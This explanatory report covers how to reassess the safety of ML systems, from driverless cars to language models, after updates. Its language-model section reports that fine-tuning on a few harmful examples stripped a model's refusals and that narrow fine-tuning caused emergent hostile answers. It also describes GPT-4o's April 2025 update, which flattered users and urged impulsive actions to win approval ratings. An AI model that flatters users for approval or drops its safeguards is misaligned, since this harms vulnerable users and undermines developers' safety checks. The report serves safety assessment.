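Zhao and colleagues apply this to a company that has tried to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. Before any road tests, the company is 90% confident that it has succeeded. It wants to be 95% confident of the weaker claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of probability is on a failure rate just above the human one, because ruling out that rate takes the most failure-free miles.

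The initial odds in the company's favour are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The odds therefore have to grow by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. If the company had started with only 10% confidence, the odds would have to grow 171-fold, which would take 476 million miles, far more than under the 3/n rule. The method reduces testing only for developers who already have strong evidence from other sources, such as a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional means.

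Now suppose that version A has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. How many clean miles B needs depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed with B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt about whether B is at least as good as A adds 19 million miles to the driving B needs. At 80% confidence that B is no worse, B needs more miles than A needed in total. The 90% confidence in the original design applied to A, and it supports B only through the weaker belief that B is no worse than A.

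Surprisingly, adding to A's clean record eventually increases the number of miles B must drive under this method, unless the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. An extremely long clean record makes it likely that A was nearly perfect, so the worst case gives more weight to the possibility that A was exceptionally good and B is an ordinary system that misses the target.

Assessors therefore need good grounds for the figure in the left-hand column, and Salako and colleagues discuss some possible grounds. If engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed, so confidence can be very high. If they fix a known fault, confidence depends on how often such fixes have made similar systems worse.

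A retrained model may fail in cases the old one handled correctly, so the developer has to rely largely on how its earlier updates turned out. Few developers have a long enough history of updates. By the 3/n rule, 20 updates in a row without a harmful one are still compatible with 15% of updates being harmful. To lower that figure to 1%, the developer would need about 300 updates in a row without a harmful one, all comparable with the new update.

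An assessor can be too optimistic about a new version even when certain that it is better than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this happens when the assessor uses the probabilities for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new system, although doing so may seem cautious.

In an invented example, there is a 90% chance that the old system's failure rate is one in 10,000 demands and a 10% chance that it is one in 10. A hundred clean tests would practically rule out the higher rate, because a system that fails once in 10 demands would almost certainly fail at least one of them. The new system is certainly no worse, but its higher possible rate is now one in 100. At that rate it would have a 37% chance of passing all hundred tests, so the improvement has made the fault easier for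 the tests to miss. After a clean run, the new system's expected failure rate is about five times what the assessor would calculate from the old probabilities.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to an unchanged car driving in new conditions. The car has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer, when bad weather is less frequent. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The paper omits the proof and leaves software updates for future work, so it does not justify applying that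 ratio to a retrained model.

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate within each version. They also depend on initial beliefs that someone can defend, and Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about ML components apply to this second requirement.

### Better on average and worse on some cases

A developer who can run both versions on the same test cases has a more direct way to check the similarity premise. Suppose the old version makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases and the new version makes 450:

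| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,550 | 450 | 10,000 |

The update corrects 200 old errors and introduces 150 new ones. Researchers call the new errors negative flips, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In a release note, this would appear as 10% fewer errors, but the outcome has changed in 350 cases, and a third of the new version's errors are negative flips.

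The harm depends on where the negative flips occur. Suppose 400 of the test images show cyclists at dusk. The old version missed 20 of them, and 100 of the 150 new errors are in this group. If the update corrects none of the old misses, the error rate for this group rises from 5% to 30%, far above what anyone relying on the old evidence would expect, even though the overall rate falls from 5% to 4.5%.

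New errors can also harm people who had adapted to the old ones. *ELODI* (2022), a paper on reducing negative flips, warns that these new errors may disrupt the software that processes a model's output or cause friction with its users. For instance, nurses may have learned to double-check an alert for dialysis patients because the old version was unreliable for those patients. If the new version fails on different patients, the nurses have no reason to double-check the alert for them.

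Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, which is 1.5% in the example. Some later papers divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 1.6% here. The two rates can differ widely when the old version was often wrong, so an assessor should check which one a developer reports.

They trained a smaller network twice on the same images. The error rate was about 30% both times, but 6.44% of the images were negative flips. Even when they replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images flipped from right to wrong.

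Developers can train a new model to produce fewer negative flips. One of the paper's methods, focal distillation, penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's output, and penalizes it more where the old model was right. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but required about sixteen times as many parameters. These results are for photographs, and an average over all images may again hide a group in which flips are common. Still, a low flip rate on test cases that cover the known hazards is some of the best evidence a developer can offer for the similarity premise.

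Robustness can regress as well as accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* describes a second kind of negative flip, in which the old model withstood deliberate manipulation of an input and the new model does not. A team that repeats only its accuracy tests would miss these flips.

### Updated and fine-tuned language models

The best-known study of changes in a language model is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 comparison of the March and June versions of ChatGPT. Besides the programming problems, they asked GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

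Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected in an essay that year, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They noticed that all the numbers in the test were prime. When they added numbers that were not, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither could reliably do the task. The study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability.

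The objection defeats the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability. It matters much less to a company that had built a product on the March version, because the product depends on how the model actually answers a fixed prompt. The distinction between capability and behaviour does help in finding a remedy, since a new prompt may be enough to restore the behaviour if the model still has the capability. The evidence about the March version was also poor from the beginning, because the test set contained only primes and a model that almost always answered "prime" would score well.

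*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) is more recent and covers many more models. The researchers had language models grade how well a passage of text answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared these grades with grades from people. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama.

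Newer versions were not consistently better. With a prompt that asked for the grade directly, exact agreement with people on one test set fell from 55.80% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.63% for GPT-5 Mini. With another method, in which the model first rated how well the passage answered a set of questions, the same update raised agreement from 38.95% to 45.06%. The effect of an update can therefore depend on how a company uses the model, and the company could not predict that effect from a general benchmark score for the new model.

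Negative flips appeared even where the average improved. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 5.7% for an update of Gemini Flash Lite that raised overall agreement, and 6.7% for the step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. To exclude random variation, they ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one test set and found that overall agreement hardly changed. They conclude that users need to validate their prompts again when the underlying model changes. The experiment has the same limit as the ChatGPT study, since a prompt rewritten for the newer model might have done better, but someone would have to write and test that prompt.

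In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found no universal signal that would let a developer predict which cases an update will break and test only those. They examined updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the model, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. On MBPP, a larger set, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems solved before.

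They then tested possible warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities for the same answer. Several were useful for some tasks, but none was best for every task and every update. Some flips occurred in cases that were not difficult for the old model, so a team that retests only the old version's borderline cases would miss them. Sheng and Lu also tried sending high-risk cases back to the old model, but present this only as a proof of concept.

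Customers can also change a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the model's refusals, though less. A company could therefore undo part of the developer's safety training while teaching the model to answer questions about its products.

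In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AI. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But the mechanism is a serious problem for the similarity premise, because the changes appeared in subjects the new training data did not mention. The developer's safety tests are evidence about the original model, so a customer who fine-tunes it needs a reason to think the results still apply.

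### The cost of holding an update back

Reassessment takes time, and the old version keeps its faults while the tests continue. Nobody would want a long delay to an update like Uber's change to its tracking software after the crash in Tempe. Supporters of frequent releases argue that many small updates make a system safer than a few large ones, because engineers can correct faults sooner and find and reverse a bad change more easily. There is some evidence that caution delays improvements. Yan and colleagues remark that companies update trained models only sporadically, even though improvements arrive steadily, because any regression may break the software that uses the output.

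The argument can be correct for a particular update. Suppose the cars in a fleet kill an average of one person a month, and an update has a 90% chance of halving that number and a 10% chance of tripling it. Releasing it at once would reduce the expected number of deaths from 1 to 0.75 a month. A month of tests would reveal a bad version, but it would also delay the likely benefit, which adds 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, expected deaths. Without the tests, a bad version would cause two additional deaths a month until someone noticed and reversed it, which adds 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, expected deaths for each month that it would stay in use.

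If the company would notice within a month, it should release the update immediately. If noticing would take six months, skipping the tests would lead to an expected 1.2 deaths, and the month of testing is worthwhile. The two options are equally good if noticing takes a little over two months. The choice therefore depends heavily on how well the company monitors the fleet, and deaths are too rare to monitor by themselves. Even without the update, this fleet would have three or more deaths in about one month out of twelve. The company would need to track more frequent events, such as near misses and hard braking, and know how they relate to fatal crashes.

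The claim that small updates carry small risks is weaker for ML components than for ordinary code. The two copies of ResNet-152 differed only in their starting numbers, which is about as small a change as a developer can make, yet they gave different outputs for a tenth of the images. A developer who argues that a change is low-risk because it is small should measure how much it changes the model's outputs.

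A staged release can reduce both problems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which the developer at first needs confidence only for a short period and a few copies of the system. If prior assurance is strong, failure-free operation during that period can support the next period and a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions work that applies the idea to automated vehicles, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low. But the experience comes from one version, so if a new version arrives before the first has built up its record, the developer must either start again or defend the premise that the two versions are similar.

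The harm that delay can cause is a reason to reassess quickly and to concentrate on what the update could have affected. It can also justify releasing an update on limited evidence when the old version has a known and serious fault, particularly if the manufacturer cannot make that version safe by restricting where the cars drive. The manufacturer should then compare the risks of the two versions openly in the safety case. After 200 trials of the new version without a failure, the manufacturer may have good reason to call it the better choice, but still cannot claim the 0.1% failure rate that 3,000 trials supported for the old one.

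## Deciding which parts of an assessment to repeat

A carmaker that retrains its stop-sign detector does not have to retest the door locks, but it needs a reason for leaving them out. It also has to find every older result that the new detector makes doubtful. Engineers do this with change impact analysis, tracing a change through the assurance case to the claims and evidence it affects. Published methods cover different parts of the work, and together they form a seven-step procedure.

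| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the assessed baseline | Exact versions of the model and the software around it, the conditions of use, the safety case, and the document behind each piece of evidence | The record omits something that turns out to matter, such as a camera setting |
| 2. Describe the change | Every difference between the old and new systems, with the reason for it | A supplier changes a part without notice, or the team lists several small changes but not their combined effect |
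| 3. Trace the change to claims and evidence | Recorded links between parts of the system, claims and evidence | Nobody recorded the links |
| 4. Repeat the affected tests | The old test data, tools and pass marks | The data are gone, or the tests look only for faults the old version might have had |
| 5. Check the interfaces | A description of what neighbouring components and users expect | Each supplier checks only its own product |
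| 6. Review the top claim | Someone with the authority to reject the change | Every test passes, but the argument no longer fits the system |
| 7. Release in stages, with a way back | Monitoring, limits that halt the release, and a stored copy of the old version | The first stage is too small to reveal a rare fault |

### Tracing a change through the safety case

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest published method to the full procedure. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera and an ML component to brake for obstacles. A vehicle that is safe on one factory floor may be unsafe on another where the corridors are a different width or the vehicles run at a different speed.

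One claim in the safety case is that a false detection, which makes the vehicle stop for nothing, is a nuisance but not a danger. Cheng and colleagues turn the argument for this claim into a formula. In simplified form:

If d(t) ≥ d_B and the model makes a false detection at time t, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + t_B

Here d is the distance to whatever is following the driverless vehicle, d_B is the longest distance the follower needs to brake, and t_B is the longest time the driverless vehicle needs to stop. The claim therefore depends on the follower keeping its distance.

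Suppose the followers are tugs that travel at 1 metre per second and brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, they need 1 metre to stop, so a rule that they stay 1.5 metres behind is enough. The factory then buys tugs that have the same brakes but travel at 2 metres per second. These need 4 metres to stop, so a false detection, which previously only caused a delay, could now cause a collision even though the ML component hasn't changed.

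To find such cases, Cheng and colleagues attach tags such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance" to each assumption and piece of evidence. An engineer who enters the tags describing the new tugs will find the claim about false detections. Sometimes the engineer can tell from the formula that no test is needed. For example, a higher frame rate only shortens the distance the vehicle travels before it reacts, so it does not weaken the safety argument.

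The amount of rework depends on what the search finds. If all the evidence is still valid, the team only updates the figures in the safety case. If some evidence has become invalid, the team may be able to restore it, for instance with more data. In the hardest cases, the team has to rebuild the argument, as when developers replace an object detector with a model that labels every pixel, because the new model makes different kinds of error. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a team might repeat some tests even if all the evidence appears valid, since the argument may have gaps. They built a research prototype but did not measure how often it misses affected evidence.

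### Missing links between evidence and claims

All of this relies on a record of which evidence supports which claim and which version of the system it came from. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes that each piece of evidence carry a list of its inputs and their version numbers. A program can then flag any evidence produced from an input that has since changed.

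Their example is a system that estimates the fuel level in a heavy road vehicle, where running out of fuel also cuts the power to the steering and brakes. Engineers had used a mathematical analysis of the software architecture to show that the software could not get stuck. If someone later moves the tasks of one part of the software into another and corrects the text that describes their function, the analysis still refers to version 1.0 of the architecture, so the program flags it as out of date. The lists can also reveal indirect dependencies, such as a durability test that supplies a failure rate to one safety analysis, which supplies its result to another.

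The proposal needs little more than careful record-keeping, which many teams lack. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering systems around their assurance cases, cites a finding that developers mostly manage the impact of changes by hand, sometimes without any record of the links. Such a team can repeat everything, which is expensive, or rely on the memory of the people who wrote the safety case, who may have left. If the team cannot reconstruct a link, it is safer to treat the evidence as affected.

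Tools can speed up the search for affected parts of a safety case if links between the system and the case exist. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that takes models of the old and new systems, a record of the differences, the safety case, and a map from the system to the safety case. It works out how the change spreads within the system, then follows the dependencies through the safety case. The tool in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) also reruns the checks for the affected part of the case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews such methods and notes that one relies on people to remove items that the tool flags but the change does not affect.

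These tools save less work after retraining than after a repair to conventional code, because the version check flags every test that used the detector. The team can keep only evidence that does not depend on the model's parameters, such as brake measurements, unless it has another argument that the old and new versions behave alike.

### The pedestrian detector after three changes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case for a pedestrian detector like the one described earlier, used in an emergency braking system. Its top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements within its operational design domain (ODD). This claim is based on three documents, which describe the whole system, the ODD and the ML component. Retraining changes the description of the component, a new camera changes the description of the system, and a move to another city changes the ODD, so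 each of these affects the top claim.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones helps limit how much of the assessment to repeat. In a presentation, Koopman (2021) divides "System avoids pedestrians" into detecting pedestrians, manoeuvring around those detected, and stopping if the car cannot manoeuvre. A new detection model directly affects only the first claim, but it can affect the other two through its output, for instance if its position estimates arrive later or are less steady than the old model's.

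The entries in this table are for cases where nothing else has changed, and a real team would have to justify each one for its own car.

| Evidence | Retraining with night images | New camera | New city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of brakes and steering | Survive | Survive | Survive for the same speeds, slopes and road surfaces |
| Hazard analysis | Survives for daytime driving; redo if the car may now drive at night | Survives, with the new camera's own faults added | Redo for local road layouts and road users |
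| Accuracy on stored images | Redo on the old images, case by case, and on new night images | Redo on images from the new camera | Survives for the old city; test on images from the new one |
| Position error | Redo | Recalculate the limit in pixels, then redo | Redo on images from the new city |
| Processing time | Survives if the network has the same structure; confirm with a short test | Redo if the image size or frame rate differs | Survives, except for denser crowds than before |
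| Handover when daylight fades | Redo if the light limit moves | Survives if a separate sensor measures the light | Survives |
| Tests of the complete car | Repeat every scenario with pedestrians | Repeat every scenario with pedestrians | Repeat a selection and add local crossings |

Retraining with night images changes the model and may also change the operational design domain (ODD). If the developers only want better detection at dusk, the ODD stays the same. If they also want the car to drive at night, the ODD expands and they have to analyse new hazards, such as oncoming headlights and people in dark clothes on unlit roads. In either case they must repeat the daytime tests, because retraining may have changed the model's output for daytime scenes.

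To test the new camera, the team could mount it and the old one on the same car and compare the detector's output on the same pedestrians. Any difference then comes from the cameras, not the traffic. Altering the old images to imitate the new camera would be cheaper, but the team would need evidence that the altered images are a good enough imitation.

The old results can help predict performance in the new city if the team recorded them separately for different groups of pedestrians. Suppose the detector finds 97% of people without umbrellas and 85% of people under umbrellas. In a dry city, where 5% of pedestrians carry umbrellas, it finds 96.4% overall. In a rainy city, where 30% do, it would find 93.4%, which is below a 95% requirement. This prediction holds only if the mix of pedestrians is the only thing that changes, so the team still has to collect local images, but it knows to include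 many people under umbrellas.

### Adelard's template and the railway process

Planning for changes before the first release makes the later analysis easier. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written at the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence research laboratory, includes an adaptation template. This template outlines the argument that a system will remain safe as it changes. It contains the claims described earlier, that an agreed change is adequate and that engineers have implemented it, as well as a claim that the organisation's procedures can handle change at all.

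To show that a change is adequate, the team assesses how it affects the system's requirements and hazards. For example, a modified ML component may need more protection from the guards around it. The part on implementation treats normal engineering procedures as adequate for conventional components. For a retrained model, it calls for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to show that the new version performs at the same level as the old one. If "the same level" means an average, negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) can go unnoticed, so an assessor should ask for a case-by-case comparison.

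Because the repeated tests may not be enough, Bloomfield and colleagues write doubts into the safety case as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. In their worked example, the team resolves the doubt about conventional components, but the doubt about retesting the ML component remains in the diagram. The person who approves the update can then see what the tests did not resolve.

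The template also advises teams to decide before making a change what evidence they will need, since some of it may be impossible to collect afterwards. It recommends a phased release when the full effect of a change is hard to determine. During a phased release, several versions are on the road together, so the team also has to show that these versions interact safely.

According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023), railway operators update safety-critical software only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long. An obstacle detector for a driverless train would need changes more often, as new situations appear on the line, so the railways need a faster procedure.

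The process connects three streams of work that companies often run separately: engineering the train, preparing the data and model, and building the safety case. Each new model goes through a fixed series of tests. Engineers test it alone, then with the other software in a simulator, then on the real hardware. On the track, the model first runs in shadow mode, without controlling the train, and later operates the train. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before release. In service, the train collects data on unfamiliar situations for the next version and switches to a safe state if it cannot handle a situation.

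Engineers can learn from a series like this which tests exist, but not which ones they may skip. Zeller and colleagues list reusing earlier results after a change as an open challenge, along with automatically adapting the safety case when the operational design domain (ODD) changes.

The project behind the process, safe.trAIn, has since tried parts of it. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the team created an example safety case for a driverless regional train and had it assessed, though only for certain functions. The team listed known problems of ML components, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness, and assigned each to the stage of development where engineers could produce evidence about it. Software generated much of this evidence, but experts still had to interpret some results, including three-dimensional charts of the data.

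The team could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data, or with unreliable behaviour in unusual cases. Both problems matter after an update, when developers are likely to use simulated scenes to save time.

A related report by Engel and Ortmeier (2025), in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, describes a platform that runs standard tests on railway models and produces digitally signed reports. This helps with a practical difficulty, because an assessor can compare two versions only if both have been through the same tests. DIN, a project partner, says that the complete driverless system was a conceptual design and was validated in a virtual test field. The published work is therefore better evidence that a team can assemble a first safety case than that the team can safely reuse most of that case for a second version.

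### Reassessment when nobody has changed the system

Change impact analysis usually starts when someone proposes an update. If the world has changed but the system has not, the analysis needs another trigger. In a presentation, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) give three questions that field data should answer: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether the data look as the developers expected.

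UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to identify which parts of an assessment to repeat. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measurement and a threshold attached to a claim in the safety case. For example, the share of pedestrians a camera misses, say 1%, is an SPI only if the safety case states how large that share may be, given the other sensors. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to correct the argument or the system. The car does not necessarily have to stop, and some violations are visible only in the records of a whole fleet.

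Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that may precede it, such as unexpected activations of a safeguard. Lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). TRL, a British transport research company, likewise advises against judging automated vehicles by a single measure based on traffic statistics.

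SPIs can detect only what someone decided to measure. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. They propose a second layer of indicators that monitor the first. One of these would record every loss that occurred without a warning from any first-layer indicator. A company that finds such cases learns that its leading indicators are inadequate, but only after the loss.

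An input-shift alarm can react earlier because it compares incoming data with the development data and doesn't need outcomes. It cannot detect concept shift, such as when a virus changes what a fever means, and it may miss unusual inputs. Zeller and Schnitzer say their train would need a reliable detector of unfamiliar scenes.

Incidents and near misses, including those at other companies, are also reasons to repeat part of an assessment. If a competitor's car fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair, for example, the team can search its own safety case for the assumption that the detector recognises wheelchairs, which takes an afternoon if the links exist.

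Reviews at fixed dates can find problems that no indicator measures. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend checking hazard logs and incident reports to see whether the assumed frequency of each hazard is still right. They also suggest looking for new threats and techniques. They do not set an interval, so an assessor should ask the company for one and the reason for it. A sensible interval would depend on how fast conditions change and how much harm could accumulate between reviews.

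Once a trigger has fired, the company can restrict the system while it investigates. Ratiu and colleagues give examples of increasing severity, including lowering speeds, closing certain areas to the vehicles and grounding the fleet. The company may then revise the safety case, the indicators or the system itself. If it changes the system, UL 4600 requires the analysis of the update to cover the SPIs too. A threshold set for the old camera may be too loose for the new one. The records must also show which configuration produced each measurement.

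For software that adapts itself, the triggers and updates become one continuous process. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) proposes gathering new evidence during operation that the software will still be safe after each adaptation, and combining it with the existing evidence.

### False alarms and late detection

A more sensitive trigger causes more unnecessary investigations but reduces the harm done before anyone reacts. The discussion of SPIs in *A More Precise Definition* includes an example for which we can calculate this trade-off. In it, a safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not show that the claim is false, because it may be the one the safety case allows.

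Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres a month and the incidents are independent. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents in a month is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

The fleet is exactly on budget when λ = 1, and its incident rate is three times as high when λ = 3. The table shows the average results of four possible triggers.

| Incidents in one month that start a reassessment | Time between false alarms if the fleet is on budget | Time to detect a tripled rate | Incidents by the time of detection |
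|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.6 months | 1.1 months | 3.2 |
| 2 or more | 3.8 months | 1.2 months | 3.7 |
| 3 or more | 12 months | 1.7 months | 5.2 |
| 4 or more | 53 months | 2.8 months | 8.5 |

Raising the trigger from two incidents to four reduces false alarms from about three a year to less than one every four years, but nearly five more incidents happen before the company detects the tripled rate. That may be acceptable if each incident is a minor scrape, but if each is a death, the company should probably accept an investigation every few months.

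For a fleet that drives a tenth of the distance, every time in the table is ten times as long, so a trigger of three incidents would take about 17 months to detect the tripled rate. This delay is a strong practical reason to track leading indicators such as hard braking. Suppose the fleet normally has 100 episodes of hard braking a month and investigates when a month's count reaches 120. It would have a false alarm about once in three years, and it would detect a 30% rise within the first month about 80% of the time.

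That is much better than counting incidents, provided that hard braking does increase before collisions do. But a company with 50 independent indicators, each this reliable, would have at least one false alarm in about three months out of four. Staff may start to dismiss the alarms, including the correct ones. Real incidents also cluster, for instance during a week of ice, which produces more false alarms than the formula predicts.

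### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of general-purpose models have fewer agreed practices to draw on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question that still needed research. In spring 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually detailed about which checks the update had passed.

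The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in distress. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

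OpenAI had put the update through its usual kinds of check:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. The results looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users. They also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experts held conversations with the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
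- A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, in which a company compares the reactions of people using different versions. They seemed to like it.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. The managers therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against the experts' impressions. They decided to release the model, and OpenAI now calls that decision wrong.

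The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the developers tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The new training signal also made the A/B test less informative. OpenAI says it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in these tests. A model trained partly to earn approval was therefore likely to do well, whether or not its answers were good for users. The trial was a staged release, but it lacked a measurement that could have justified halting it.

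OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when the other figures look good. It said it would give more weight to experts' conversations with the model and might let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because it had said too little about this one in its release notes. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the release, so they do not show how it has handled later updates.

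Repeating OpenAI's old tests could not have caught this failure, because none of them covered it. Regression tests check for failures that someone has already thought of. To find a new kind, a team has to start from the description of the change and ask what else it might cause. Here, the team could have asked what a model might learn to do to earn more thumbs-up ratings. Flattery is an obvious answer, and the team could then have tested for it, for example by giving each version of the model bad plans and counting how often it endorsed them.

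## When the law treats a changed system as a new one

Engineers can limit a reassessment to what a change affected. Regulators also need to know whether the changed product is still the one its supplier assessed. If it is not, the legal procedure starts again, and a customer who made the change may become legally responsible for the product. The EU's AI Act calls a change with these consequences a substantial modification.

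The rule applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools and AI in many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

### One condition and two triggers

The definition is in Article 3(23) of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. As a formula:

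substantial = unforeseen AND (compliance affected OR assessed purpose modified)

Because only unforeseen changes count, later changes are compared with the initial assessment. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad that assessment is. A vendor that assesses its hiring tool only for shop jobs has less to test before launch, but a customer who later wants to use it to hire accountants may face a new assessment. The Act also exempts changes that the provider of a learning system specified in advance.

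The compliance trigger is hard to apply because the Act does not specify how large the effect must be. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The definition requires an actual effect. A provider can rarely tell whether retraining has affected accuracy without testing the new version, so it has to do part of a reassessment to find out whether it needs one.

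The purpose trigger can apply even if nobody has edited any code. A system's intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states, so moving the same software to a new context may change that purpose.

Neither trigger applies when the system stays the same but the conditions around it change. The pandemic that disrupted Michigan's sepsis alert, for example, would not have counted as a substantial modification. The Act addresses such cases by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release.

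Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if it stays with its current user. The amended text of Article 43 retains this rule. For most of the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. The same company may therefore decide whether its change is substantial and assess the modified system. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, but a company that wrongly judges its change to be minor may not hear from them until something goes wrong.

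### The Blue Guide's older test

The idea comes from EU product law. The Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022, which explains the EU's product rules, has three criteria for deciding when a modified product is a new one. In CERRE's summary, they are:

- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
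- Someone makes the modified product available or, where applicable, puts it into service.

For example, a workshop that replaces a conveyor belt's worn motor with an identical one has repaired the conveyor. If the new motor doubles the belt's speed, workers face a greater risk of injury, and the conveyor may count as a new product. Under the guide, software updates and repairs may likewise count as maintenance as long as they do not affect the product's compliance.

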